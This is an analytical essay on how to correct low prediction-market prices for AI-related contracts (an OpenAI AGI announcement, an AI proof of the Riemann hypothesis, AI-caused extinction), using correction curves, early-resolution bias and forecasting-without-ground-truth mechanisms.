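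Deployment also depends on permission. Journals decide whether a language model can be listed as an author on a scientific paper, and a model that writes better papers doesn't change their policies. A forecaster who had learned from mathematics that AI moves faster than people expect would not have forecast that question any better by applying the lesson.

There is very little evidence on harm. The 2% price on AI being linked to a rise in American unemployment in 2025 was right, but the question required a direct link, which is hard to establish even if AI does eliminate jobs. The same Manifold user asked whether someone would sue an AI provider over its AI's actions by the end of 2025, and that market ended at 84%. Small harms that lead to a lawsuit seem to be common, and traders expected them.

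This record doesn't cover the large harms that people argue about. Catastrophe contracts pay nothing in any year before a catastrophe, so the slow years in the example above would produce a run of NOs whatever the chance of a fast one. The tournament also doesn't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between those estimates and participants' accuracy on the 38 settled near-term questions.

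People disagree about whether underestimates of AI capabilities should raise estimates of harm. Yudkowsky thinks they should, because methods that can prove the Riemann hypothesis ought to work on any goal that allows clear tests, including improving AI. Williams considers it possible that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a system that can settle the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Others suggest that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts this but replies that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may then be easier than expected too.

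## Whether correction curves from resolved markets carry over to AI questions

Too few AI contracts have resolved to measure how far off their prices are. Anyone who wants to correct those prices has to use a correction estimated from contracts on other subjects, such as elections, football and the price of bitcoin. The fifth premise of the ceiling reading is that such a correction also holds for AI contracts, either in direction only (the weak version) or in both direction and size (the strong version).

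### The logistic correction curve

A correction curve turns a price into the frequency with which contracts at that price have paid. The usual form is

p* = σ(a + b × logit p)

Here p is the price in dollars, p* is the corrected probability, a is the intercept and b is the slope. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a logit back into a probability.

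In terms of odds, the formula takes the odds implied by the price, raises them to the power b, and multiplies the result by e^a. A price of 13 cents implies odds of 0.13/0.87, or 0.149. With a at 0 and b at 2, the odds become 0.022, which is a probability of 2.2%.

A slope above 1 lowers low prices and raises high ones, and it leaves 50 cents unchanged if the intercept is zero. It fits a market where longshots cost too much and favorites too little. The intercept multiplies the odds by the same factor at every price. If the slope is 1, an intercept of 0.69 doubles the odds, so 13 cents becomes 23% and 50 cents becomes 67%.

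To fit the curve, a researcher collects past prices and outcomes and finds the values of a and b that make those outcomes most likely. Suppose 20-cent contracts paid 12% of the time and 80-cent contracts paid 88%. The errors are symmetric around 50 cents, so the intercept is zero, and the slope is 1.44. If the contracts paid 16% and 91% of the time instead, the slope would be almost the same, 1.43, but the intercept would be 0.33.

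### Slopes by subject and horizon

Le fitted curves of this kind to 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The main analysis sorts Kalshi's trades into six subjects, nine time horizons and four trade sizes, and fits a separate curve to each of the 216 combinations. Averaged over subjects and sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes to 1.32 when more than a month remains.

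Most of the AI contracts people argue about have more than a month to run, so the table applies the slopes for that horizon, pooled over trade sizes, to prices of 13 cents and 3 cents. It sets the intercept to zero.

| Subject on Kalshi | Slope beyond one month | Probability at 13 cents | Probability at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
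| Crypto | 1.36 | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 13.9% | 3.4% |

The slope is above 1 for five of the six subjects, which supports the weak version of the premise, but the strong version is poorly supported. A price of 13 cents on OpenAI announcing AGI would be corrected to 3.6% if the contract behaves like a political one, and to 13.9%, slightly above the price, if it behaves like one on an awards show. At 3 cents, the highest corrected probability is about 14 times the lowest.

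The figures for 3 cents are also extrapolations, because the main fits use only prices between 5 and 95 cents. When Le repeated the analysis with prices from 2 to 98 cents and from 1 to 99, the model explained about as much of the variation in slopes as before. That is reassuring about the slopes but doesn't show that the curve is accurate at 3 cents. Trades at middling prices largely determine the fit, and a curve that matches them well can still be wrong by a factor of two near zero. On Polymarket, the direction of the error below 4 cents changes from one price band to the next, which a two-parameter curve can't reproduce.

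The corrections are also much larger than those from direct counts. With a slope of 1.73, a 5-cent price becomes 0.6%, whereas Becker found that Kalshi's 5-cent contracts paid out 4.18% of the time. Becker's figure pools every horizon, and most trades on Kalshi happen close to resolution, so both results can be right. But anyone who uses the larger correction is relying entirely on the long-horizon data.

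The correction also depends on the exchange. On Polymarket, where the 13-cent OpenAI contract trades, Le found slopes beyond one month of 1.34 for sports, 1.08 for politics and 1.07 for crypto. Applying these slopes to 13 cents gives 7.3%, 11.3% and 11.5%. For politics at the same horizon, a 13-cent price corrects to 3.6% on one exchange and 11.3% on the other.

### No category for AI

Applying a slope from resolved markets to AI contracts makes sense only if they resemble the contracts used to estimate it. None of the six subjects is AI. On Polymarket, 42.5% of the markets were labeled "Other", a group that included technology launches, and Le did not estimate a slope for that group.

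When Le removed one of the 216 combinations and predicted its slope from the rest, the model explained 71.5% of the variation. When Le removed a whole subject, the predictions were poor. The model doesn't cover AI, so predicting slopes for AI questions is closer to the second test.

Contracts within one subject also differ, so choosing the closest subject doesn't solve the problem. Depending on the horizon, slopes ran from 1.19 to 4.02 for contracts on state governors and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. AI contracts are at least as varied. A contract on a release date, one on a company's statement and one on a mathematical proof may have little in common beyond their connection to AI.

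A contract on what OpenAI's leaders will say looks most like contracts on what an administration will do. If so, the correct slope could be above or below 1.

The political slope of 1.73 may not suit a small market, because the slope varies with trade size. For political contracts on Kalshi, with all horizons pooled, it was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The table's slopes are weighted by the number of contracts traded, so large trades dominate them. Giving each trade equal weight lowers the political slope by 0.33 on average. The OpenAI contract's trades in June 2026 were mostly worth a few dollars each. With a slope of 1.19, its price of 13 cents corrects to a probability of 9.4%. On Polymarket, however, the difference between large and small trades was not reliable.

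Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes between subjects comes from measurement error. The true slopes for politics and entertainment are therefore probably closer together than 1.73 and 0.96, and the true range of corrections is probably narrower than 3.6% to 13.9%. But an observer still doesn't know where in that range AI belongs.

### A month is not five years

The longest horizon in Le's analysis is "one month or more", so a contract with five weeks left gets the same slope as one with four years left. Most of the evidence seems to come from the shorter end. In politics, the median single-contract trade took place about five weeks before the contract closed, and the median trade of 2 to 100 contracts about two months before. The Kalshi data run from July 2021 to December 2025, so they can't include any trade made five years before its contract resolved.

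There is good evidence that the time left until a market expires affects how accurate its prices are. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) built a model in which prices become less accurate the further away the expiry date is, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. They tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets and found that prices were reasonably accurate when little time remained but significantly biased for more distant events.

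The same pattern could arise because the contracts that trade a month ahead are often not the ones that trade an hour ahead. To rule this out, Le looked at 2,859 contracts that traded in each of four broad periods. Among these, the slope rose from 1.34 in the last day to 1.63 beyond a month for politics, and from 0.89 to 1.37 for sports. The results for crypto and weather were erratic. So horizon appears to affect the slope in politics and sports, but nobody has measured how the slope changes between one month and five years.

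If the cost of locking up money causes the effect, an observer could calculate it instead of extrapolating. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) sets out a method for Polymarket that uses the prices of near-certain contracts to estimate how much traders discount a dollar that arrives later, then divides other prices by that discount. If a near-certain contract with a year to run costs 96 cents, the discount is 0.96. The test is whether the adjusted prices are equally accurate at every horizon.

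Adjusting for locked capital can only raise a price. At 4% a year, a 3-cent price with five years to run becomes 3.65 cents, so 3.65% is the highest probability that locked capital alone allows. The adjustment could explain why distant favorites are underpriced, but it makes distant longshots look even more overpriced. The price of a near-certain YES also doesn't measure how many enthusiasts are holding up the price of a longshot.

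### Curves from another year

A curve fitted on last year's contracts may not suit this year's. Qiu and Qiu tested this with Polymarket contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. They fitted their curve on 1,585 city-days from December 2025 through May 2026, chose its settings using June, and tested it on 310 city-days in July. The curve was more flexible than a logistic one because it could bend differently at low, middle and high prices, but it made no significant difference. One standard measure of error fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445.

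A betting test gave a similar result. In the earlier period, contracts under 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 points two days before the temperature peaked. If that error had persisted, buying NO on all such contracts in July, again two days before the peak, would have earned nearly 1%. The 11,924 simulated purchases instead lost 0.13% before fees. Either the error had disappeared or it had been partly chance to begin with.

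The bias also changed as the outcome approached. Longshots were overpriced 30 to 48 hours ahead and slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours ahead, when favorites were heavily overpriced. Six hours ahead, contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. A single correction curve for all weather contracts would average errors in opposite directions.

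Weather is an unusually easy case for transfer, since the same type of question resolves every day and July's temperatures behave much like May's. AI contracts from 2024 and 2025 were about a different technology from the one traders are now pricing. Le leaves open whether the slopes are stable over time even for elections and sports.

### How many independent events there are

Hundreds of millions of trades provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Thousands of people may trade one contract, and a single outcome settles all their trades. Contracts on the same election are also linked. When Le grouped trades by event, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as the usual formula gives.

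A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a standard error 50 times larger means the trades carry about as much information as a sample 2,500 times smaller. A million trades are worth roughly 400 independent ones. The Kalshi politics data contain 4.9 million trades but only 850 groups of related events for the analysis of trade size.

AI contracts would do worse in such a calculation, because they all depend on the pace of AI progress. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, makes the same point about long-range forecasts. A forecaster could make hundreds of ten-year predictions today, but an error about the rate of economic and technological development would affect many of them at once. If she drew the wrong lesson from the results, she might need another ten years to find out.

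An observer must therefore choose between a large sample of contracts that may not resemble AI contracts and a small sample of contracts that do. A common compromise in statistics is to start with the slope for all subjects and adjust it toward the AI data as they accumulate. With only dozens of related AI contracts, the slope would hardly change.

### The early-resolution trap

A contract on an event "by 2030" can resolve YES on any day before the deadline, but it normally can't resolve NO until the deadline passes. A sample of only resolved contracts therefore includes the early YES resolutions but leaves out the open contracts that will later resolve NO.

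Suppose 400 contracts on events by the end of 2029 cost 10 cents each at the start of 2026. The price is exactly right, so 40 of the contracts will pay, 10 in each of the four years. At the end of 2026, 10 have resolved, and all 10 paid. A researcher who counts only those would conclude that 10-cent contracts always pay.

The mistake is obvious with those contracts alone but easy to miss when they are mixed with others. A researcher might add 100 contracts that cost 10 cents and expire at the end of 2026. If 7 of them pay, they were overpriced by 3 points. But among all resolved contracts, 17 of 110 paid, or 15.5%, so the researcher concludes that 10-cent contracts are underpriced. The true figure for all 500 contracts is 9.4%.

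Le's curves and the returns calculated by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe both use only resolved contracts. For most subjects this leaves out little, since about 96% of the contracts traded on Polymarket had resolved by the end of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data. In Tech, the category closest to AI, 3,656 of 4,308 had resolved, leaving 15% open. Only Politics had a larger share open, about 19%.

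Counting only contracts whose scheduled deadline has passed, including any that resolved early, avoids this trap. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ran a version of this check by keeping only contracts scheduled to close at least 30 or 90 days before their data end. With every dollar weighted equally, the loss on longshots grew from 19.35% to 22.76% with the 30-day cutoff and 24.44% with the 90-day cutoff, as one would expect after removing early hits. With every contract weighted equally, the loss became a gain. The cutoffs also removed other contracts, including many that lasted only a few minutes, and in the equal-contract average this evidently had a larger effect than removing early hits.

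The same rule affects the few cheap AI contracts settled so far. Counting only expired contracts would leave six misses and no hits, because the two events that happened had deadlines after December 5, 2026.

Some contracts can resolve early only to NO. For example, a contract on a company keeping its chief executive through 2029 can resolve NO at any time but can resolve YES only at the end. A record that leaves out open contracts of this type makes YES look too expensive. Most AI contracts ask whether something new will happen, so those that resolve early usually resolve YES.

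Early resolution also distorts comparisons between horizons. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* measures the horizon to the date a market actually closed, and Le measures it to the contract's close. If an exchange closes a contract as soon as the event happens, the recorded horizon depends on the outcome.

If 100 contracts trade at 10 cents two months before their deadline and that price is exactly right, ten will pay, which in this example means five in each month. The five that pay in the first month close less than a month after the trade, so they count as short-horizon contracts. Of the 95 left in the long-horizon group, five pay, or 5.3%. As a result, 10-cent contracts in that group appear to pay about half as often as they should, even though they were priced correctly.

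If half of the payouts come early at every price, this error halves the odds at every price, which produces an intercept of −0.69 and leaves the slope at 1. A correction that uses only the slope avoids this error, but one that also uses the long-horizon intercept doesn't. An observer of an open contract also can't know which horizon will apply until she knows whether the event happens.

### A positive intercept could cancel the slope

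The corrections in the table set the intercept to zero. Le advises against this unless the intercept is close to zero, and for many combinations it isn't. In politics the average intercept is −0.01, but the average absolute value is 0.21. In crypto the average absolute value is 0.41, and the largest is 1.67.

A slope b above 1 lowers prices below 50 cents, and a positive intercept raises them. The two effects cancel when the intercept equals (b − 1) times the absolute value of the price's logit. With a slope of 1.36, that takes an intercept of 0.68 at 13 cents and 1.25 at 3 cents, because the slope has a stronger effect on lower prices. If the intercept for AI contracts were 0.68, a 13-cent price would need no correction, and prices between 13 and 50 cents would be too low.

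| Slope | Intercept that cancels it at 13 cents | Intercept that cancels it at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 1.36 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| 1.73 | 1.39 | 2.54 |

The intercept may be positive for contracts on what AI systems can do, since forecasters gave low probabilities to benchmark scores and mathematical proofs that were then achieved. It may be negative for contracts on what companies will announce, since Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's YES contracts about a single company or person paid out 4.5 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Entertainment contracts, which also depend on decisions by people and organizations, have an average intercept of −0.16 in Le's data. With that intercept and the entertainment slope of 0.96, a 13-cent price becomes 12.1%, compared with 13.9% using the slope alone.

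A single intercept for all AI contracts would average these two groups and could be wrong for both. An observer should be much less confident that the price is too high for a contract on a theorem than for a contract on an announcement.

The intercept is easiest to measure with contracts near 50 cents, where the slope has no effect. With an intercept of 0.68, those contracts pay about 66% of the time. By the two-standard-error rule, about 40 independent contracts would be enough to distinguish that from 50%, compared with roughly 2,800 to detect the usual error at 5 cents. But AI contracts from the same year aren't independent, so 40 from one fast year could easily pay 66% of the time even if prices were right on average over many years.

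Counting contracts that resolved early while leaving out those still open biases the intercept upward, because it removes contracts at every price that would later resolve No. A researcher who found a positive intercept for AI questions would therefore need to check that she had waited for the deadlines before concluding that traders underestimate the technology.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

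Some questions can't build a record of outcomes that forecasters could be checked against today. A contract on human extinction can't pay anyone if extinction happens, and a contract on an event by 2100 won't resolve in time to be useful. For such questions, researchers have proposed paying forecasters for agreeing with other well-informed people instead of with the outcome.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and reward each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. They hope the easiest way to predict what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer carefully.

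Their own example shows how this could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each gets a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modeling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same number, the only stable result is for all three to do it.

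Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had prizes awarded at random. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the control group.

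The result is less encouraging for low probabilities. On a second measure, which covers the extremes by including each person's 5th and 95th percentile estimates, the people scored on outcomes did significantly better than those scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51). The superforecasters in the experiment were also competing on accuracy against real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were trying to match people with an incentive to be accurate. Neither group has that incentive on extinction questions.

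Agreement also fails as a test when both groups share an error. If both put an AI catastrophe at 1% and the true risk is 10%, everyone earns the full reward. The method also rewards people for hiding what they know if others are unlikely to know it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But each person might have only a 0.1% chance of finding an unpublished result inside an AI company. All 50 would then miss it 95% of the time, and an insider could expect to earn more by forecasting as if she didn't know it.

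Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. They argue that even modest gains in information, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would be worth a great deal because so many lives are at stake. This is a good argument for using the method to get forecasters to think hard, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers upper or lower bounds.

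### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring collects forecasts in parallel. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a version that works like a market. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and report their own. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast stands in for the outcome. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the market toward that forecast.

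Suppose the market stands at 3%, and a trader moves it to 5%. If the final forecast is 6%, her score is 0.06 × ln(0.05/0.03) + 0.94 × ln(0.95/0.97), or about 0.011. If the final forecast is 3%, her score is about −0.005. With a payment of $1,000 per unit, she gains $11 or loses $5. She collects the money as soon as the market ends, so she has a reason to bet on extinction, which she lacks with an ordinary contract because it would pay only after everyone was dead.

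The design has to stop people from trying to influence the last forecast. If enough people with independent information report after a forecaster, a misleading report from her has almost no effect on the last forecast, and she does best by saying what she believes. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this assuming that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior beliefs, and receive separate pieces of information that are independent given the true answer.

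Those assumptions fit AI catastrophe poorly. People who disagree about it often disagree about the starting point as well as the evidence, and most of them read the same papers and watch the same model releases. The design also has stable results other than honest forecasting. Everyone could repeat the same number, although nobody would then earn anything, or everyone could swap the meanings of YES and NO. Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing the design on real people to future work.

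*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a market with no outcome behind it as a bubble, whose price has no underlying value. It also explains why one apparent success is not evidence that such markets work. Researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and its prices predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices instead. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results when they traded, so the accuracy came from an ordinary market.

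The objection is strongest against a market that pays its closing price, like a play-money extinction question that people buy hoping to sell later. Random stopping and the distance between a trader and the final forecast make manipulation harder, but the last few people receive a flat fee, so they have no financial reason to be right.

Neither method can supply a correction curve, because a curve needs pairs of forecasts and outcomes. A self-resolving market instead produces pairs of early and late forecasts. Fitting a curve to these would show how opinion tends to move, and a slope of 1 with a zero intercept would mean only that early forecasts are good guides to later ones. Researchers can check both methods on short-term questions, as Karger and colleagues did, but applying the result to AI catastrophe would again mean relying on evidence from a different kind of question, with horizons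 of weeks instead of decades.

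## Adjusting three prices step by step

A low price on an AI contract differs from the probability of the event for several reasons. The steps below correct for them in order, going from the quoted price to the chance that the contract pays, and then to the chance of the target event.

1. Take the bid and the ask instead of the last trade. This turns one number into a range.
2. Check that both sides can collect, then compute the no-trade range, using the ask and the buyer's fee for the top and the bid and the seller's fee for the bottom. For a cheap contract, the bottom falls a lot and the top rises a little.
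3. Find a near-impossible contract on the same exchange with the same end date. Its price shows how much NO buyers leave uncorrected, so it replaces the interest rate assumed for the bottom of the range. It doesn't affect the top.
4. Apply a correction curve if it comes from the same exchange and from contracts of similar subject and length, and if the price is in the range used to fit it. A slope above 1 lowers a cheap price, and a positive intercept raises it.
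5. Correct for wording. The probability goes up if the target event could happen without a payout, and down if the contract could pay without the event.
6. Correct for the value ratio. The probability goes up if a dollar would be worth less after the event, and down if it would be worth more.
7. Weigh the record of similar questions, which can widen the interval or favor one end of it.

If wording and the value ratio both matter, the adjustment for the value ratio comes first, because the wording formula takes the chance of a payout as an input. The order makes no difference for the three contracts below.

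### Corrections that overlap

A correction curve compares traded prices with outcomes, so its slope reflects every cause of the gap between them. Le lists possible causes, including a taste for risk, misjudged small probabilities, disagreement among traders, limits on betting against a price, and fees. Le concludes that the data can't single out one cause. A fitted slope therefore already includes the average effect of price floors and enthusiastic buyers, and someone who subtracts a floor before applying the slope corrects for the same overpricing twice.

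The error can be large. Polymarket's sports slope of 1.34 turns a price of 13 cents into 7.3%. Subtracting the 2.5-cent price of a near-impossible contract first gives 10.8%, and applying the slope then lowers that to 5.6%. Also subtracting the 4.5 points by which Kalshi's YES contracts on single companies and people were overpriced leaves 1.1%.

To avoid this, the floor calculation and the curve should each start from the quoted price, not from the other's result. If they give different ranges, the observer keeps the wider one. The corrections for wording and the value ratio are separate, because a curve fitted on football and elections measures only how often contracts pay out in a world where money keeps its value.

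### OpenAI announcing AGI

In May 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had a bid of 12 cents, an ask of 13 and about seven months to run.

| Step | Interval | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bid and ask | 12% to 13% | Sets the starting range |
| No-trade range at 4% a year, with fees | 9.5% to 13.8% | Bottom down, top slightly up |
| Near-impossible contract | 8.3% to 13.8% | Bottom down |
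| Correction curve | 5.3% to 13.9% | Bottom down |
| Wording, if the target is the announcement | 5.3% to 13.9% | None |
| Wording, if the target is AGI itself | 0% to 25% | Both ways |
| Value ratio of 1 | No change | None |

The near-impossible contract used as a control is Polymarket's *OpenAI acquired before 2027?*, which involves the same company and has the same end date as the AGI contract. It stood at 4% in August. An agreement to buy OpenAI is unlikely but possible, so part of the 4% is probably a real chance, and subtracting all of it makes the bottom of the interval too low. The result depends heavily on the choice of control. In April, Struct listed contracts on Baidu or Microsoft having the best AI model at the end of June at 0.1%, and people who bet against those accepted a return of about 0.6% a year. If NO buyers in the AGI contract accepted a similar return, the bottom would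 be close to 12%.

The curve only partly meets its conditions. The price is inside the fitted range, but Le's three Polymarket slopes for contracts with more than a month to run don't include one for AI. The interval uses all three slopes, which range from 1.07 to 1.34, and an intercept anywhere between −0.21 and 0.21. An intercept of magnitude 0.21 is typical for Kalshi's political contracts.

For AGI itself, the table uses an assumed 50% chance that OpenAI announces AGI if some company builds it in time, and a 2% to 10% chance that OpenAI announces it if nobody builds it. The top of the interval rises to almost twice the ask, and the bottom falls to zero because false announcements alone could account for the whole price.

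The evidence available in May favored the lower half of the interval for the announcement. The 2025 versions of the question on Polymarket and Manifold had both ended without one, although both were about the same announcement and so weren't independent evidence. A reasonable estimate was therefore about 9%. Greg Brockman's remarks in September came close enough to an official announcement that 5% looks too low in retrospect, but an observer in May couldn't have known that.

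### The Riemann hypothesis in October 2025

Manifold's market on the Riemann hypothesis gave 3% to a proof by an AI model and 8% to a human and an AI working together, for a total of 11%. Adding the two probabilities avoids having to decide which answer fits Levent Alpöge's proof.

Manifold shows one price, not a bid and an ask, so the difference between the two surviving copies of the page is a rough substitute for the spread. The joint answer was at 8% in one copy and 20% in the other. If the AI-only answer was at 3% in both, adding it gives a range of 11% to 23%.

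The procedure could stop at the second step, because the market cancels all bets if nobody produces a proof, so skeptics can't win anything. Strictly, the price is compatible with any probability from 0 to 100%. An observer can continue only by treating 11% to 23% as the opinion of about twenty people.

This also rules out using the answer for a human working without significant AI help as a control. That answer looks like one because it stood at 3% even though unaided humans had been failing since 1859. Subtracting 3 cents from each of the other answers would cut the total from 11% to about 5%. But the subtraction assumes that NO buyers set the price, and in this market they had nothing to gain.

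The correction curve doesn't apply either, because this was a play-money market about mathematics with few traders, and no one has fitted a curve to contracts like that.

The wording requires the proof to appear in a journal, which raises the top of the range. If an observer in 2025 had given a proof a 70% chance of meeting that requirement in time, the top would have risen to 33%. The bottom would have stayed at 11%, in case the requirement made no difference. The value ratio is 1, because proving a theorem doesn't change what money is worth.

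Evidence from similar questions was mixed. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI on competition mathematics, which supports the top of the range. But the Metaculus median of 2059 implies only about a 4% chance by the end of 2027, assuming a constant rate. Allowing for both gives a final interval of 4% to 33%.

### What the wrong curve would have cost

Applying the slope of 1.73 for Kalshi's political contracts anyway would have lowered the forecast from 11% to 2.6%. The proof arrived, so the correction would have made the forecast worse. The original probability was 4.2 times the corrected one.

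This example was chosen in hindsight and is interesting only because the proof arrived. In the same month, another Manifold market gave a 17% chance that AI would solve one of 129 listed conjectures before 2026. The political slope would have cut that to 6%. No solution came, so the corrected forecast would have given 94% to the actual outcome instead of 83%, an improvement by a factor of 1.13.

Under the logarithmic score, which multiplies together the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened, it takes about twelve gains of this size to offset one loss like Riemann's. The cut is therefore worth making only if fewer than about one in 13 such contracts pay out.

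A fairer test covers all nine low-priced AI markets that were chosen by rule, with prices from 0.1% to 18%. The political slope would have improved the forecasts for the seven events that didn't happen and worsened them for the two that did. Overall, it would have lowered the product of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes by a factor of almost eight. This is weaker evidence against the slope than it looks, because the Riemann proof settled both markets that came true.

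### AI wiping out humanity before 2030

Manifold's question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 4% in January 2025. The procedure fails at its second step because a YES holder can't collect. Betting on NO isn't attractive either, since, as Scrooge McDuck points out in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Manifold users can get higher annual returns on other questions than by waiting years for this one to resolve. Because neither side has much incentive to correct the price, it is compatible with any probability from 0 to 100%.

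The value ratio is zero, so the formula can't recover a probability from the price, and no later step narrows that interval. A near-impossible contract of the same length would measure how little NO buyers care, but the interval's upper end would still be 100%. Applying the slope from political markets would turn 4% into 0.4%, but no question of this kind has ever resolved to YES, so there is no evidence for that figure. The wording matters, if at all, because most people also want to know about disasters that leave survivors, which are at least as likely as extinction.

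The 4% is still an opinion, which an observer can check against others. Two months later, Manifold's question on AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030 stood at 5%. Together the two figures imply an 80% chance that such a disaster would kill everyone. The LessWrong essay *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave only a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out even most of humanity, though individual estimates were often far from that.

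If the larger event has a 50% chance of bringing extinction, its 5% price supports a chance of extinction of at most 2.5%, while the 4% price on extinction supports at least an 8% chance of the larger event. In February 2026, Manifold's question about a rogue AI causing a million deaths, a much smaller disaster, also had the period ending in 2030 at only 3%. Opinions may have changed in the meantime, but that question had eight traders, too few to tell.

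### What a wide interval leaves intact

A price compatible with any probability from 0 to 25% is a poor guide to the level, but it can be a better guide to changes and differences in probability, because some of the errors cancel.

A 3-cent contract on a disaster that leaves survivors implies a probability of 3% at a value ratio of 1 and 23.6% at a ratio of 0.1. If the price rises to 6 cents, those probabilities become 6% and 39%. The odds roughly double in both cases, because the value ratio scales the odds before and after the move by the same factor. An intercept in a correction curve cancels for the same reason. A positive slope can change the size of the move but not its direction. This method fails at a value ratio of zero, so a move in an extinction price shows only that opinions, or the people trading, have changed.

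Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, including 199 conflict contracts that resolve daily or weekly. Together, the conflict contracts measure escalation almost in real time, and the essay names energy traders and shipping companies as beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. AI contracts usually trade too thinly to track risk this way. Struct recorded about $9,100 of liquidity in the OpenAI contract in June, and at that level a single person could move the price by a cent.

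Comparing a contract's price change with that of another contract ending on the same day removes most of the downward drift caused by the falling floor. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that Polymarket gave a 29% chance of someone acquiring OpenAI by the end of 2026. By August, that had fallen to 4%. The Information put the AGI contract at 11% to 15% in late 2025, and it was still in that range in June. If general enthusiasm for bets on OpenAI had been holding up both prices, both should have fallen as that enthusiasm faded.

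The same pair shows how a control can mislead. The Deep View wrote that OpenAI's valuation made an acquisition very difficult, yet the acquisition contract was trading at 29%. Subtracting that price from the AGI contract's would have given a negative probability. A rumored takeover of a famous company is a poor control because a control has to be an event that almost nobody would buy on its merits.

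Prices for successive deadlines also imply a chance for each year. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* listed Kalshi's contracts at 64 cents for an announcement before 2029, 71 cents for before 2030 and 73 cents for before 2031. These prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement in 2029 if none comes earlier, and a 7% chance in 2030 if none comes before then. Traders may expect companies to have stopped using the term "AGI" by 2030, since the rules don't accept phrases such as "AGI-like". Locked capital could also explain the low figure if traders earn no interest on their positions. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with four and a half years to run could stay at 73 cents even if the probability were 87%.

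Comparing two ladders removes part of the wording problem. In April, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents, according to Solflare, and two months later the contract on any company doing so cost 71. Both pay on an announcement, true or not, so interpreting the gap doesn't require a definition of AGI. The gap suggests about a 27% chance that some other company makes the announcement and OpenAI doesn't. Correcting for the usual bias with a slope above 1 would lower the 44 and raise the 71, which widens the gap, so that bias can't have created it.

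### Using a bound in a decision

Suppose Kalshi listed a ten-year contract on an AI disaster that most people survive, and YES cost 3 cents. With 3.5% interest on positions, selling YES on even an impossible event isn't worthwhile below 4.7 cents, so the price sets no lower bound on the disaster's probability. The top of the no-trade range is 3.1%. If a dollar keeps its value after the disaster, the upper bound on the probability is therefore about 3%. If a dollar might keep only a tenth of its value, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 24%.

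Suppose a government puts the damage from such a disaster at $10 trillion and is considering a safeguard that would halve its probability. The safeguard is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability times $5 trillion. With a ceiling of 3%, the government can justify rejecting any safeguard that costs more than about $150 billion, but with an interval of 0 to 24%, it can justify rejecting only those that cost more than $1.2 trillion.

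Neither range justifies adopting a safeguard, however cheap, because both start at zero. A safeguard that costs $20 billion is worth buying if the probability is above 0.4%, but a probability with a ceiling of 3% could be above or below that. The government would need other evidence about the danger, such as test results or the judgment of people who study it.

The two bounds lead to different decisions on a $400 billion safeguard that is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 8%. Under the ceiling, the government should reject it. Under the interval, an adviser who puts the danger at 10% is consistent with the market price, and the government has to consider her reasons. Dismissing her by citing the 3-cent price requires showing that a dollar would keep at least 37% of its value after the disaster.
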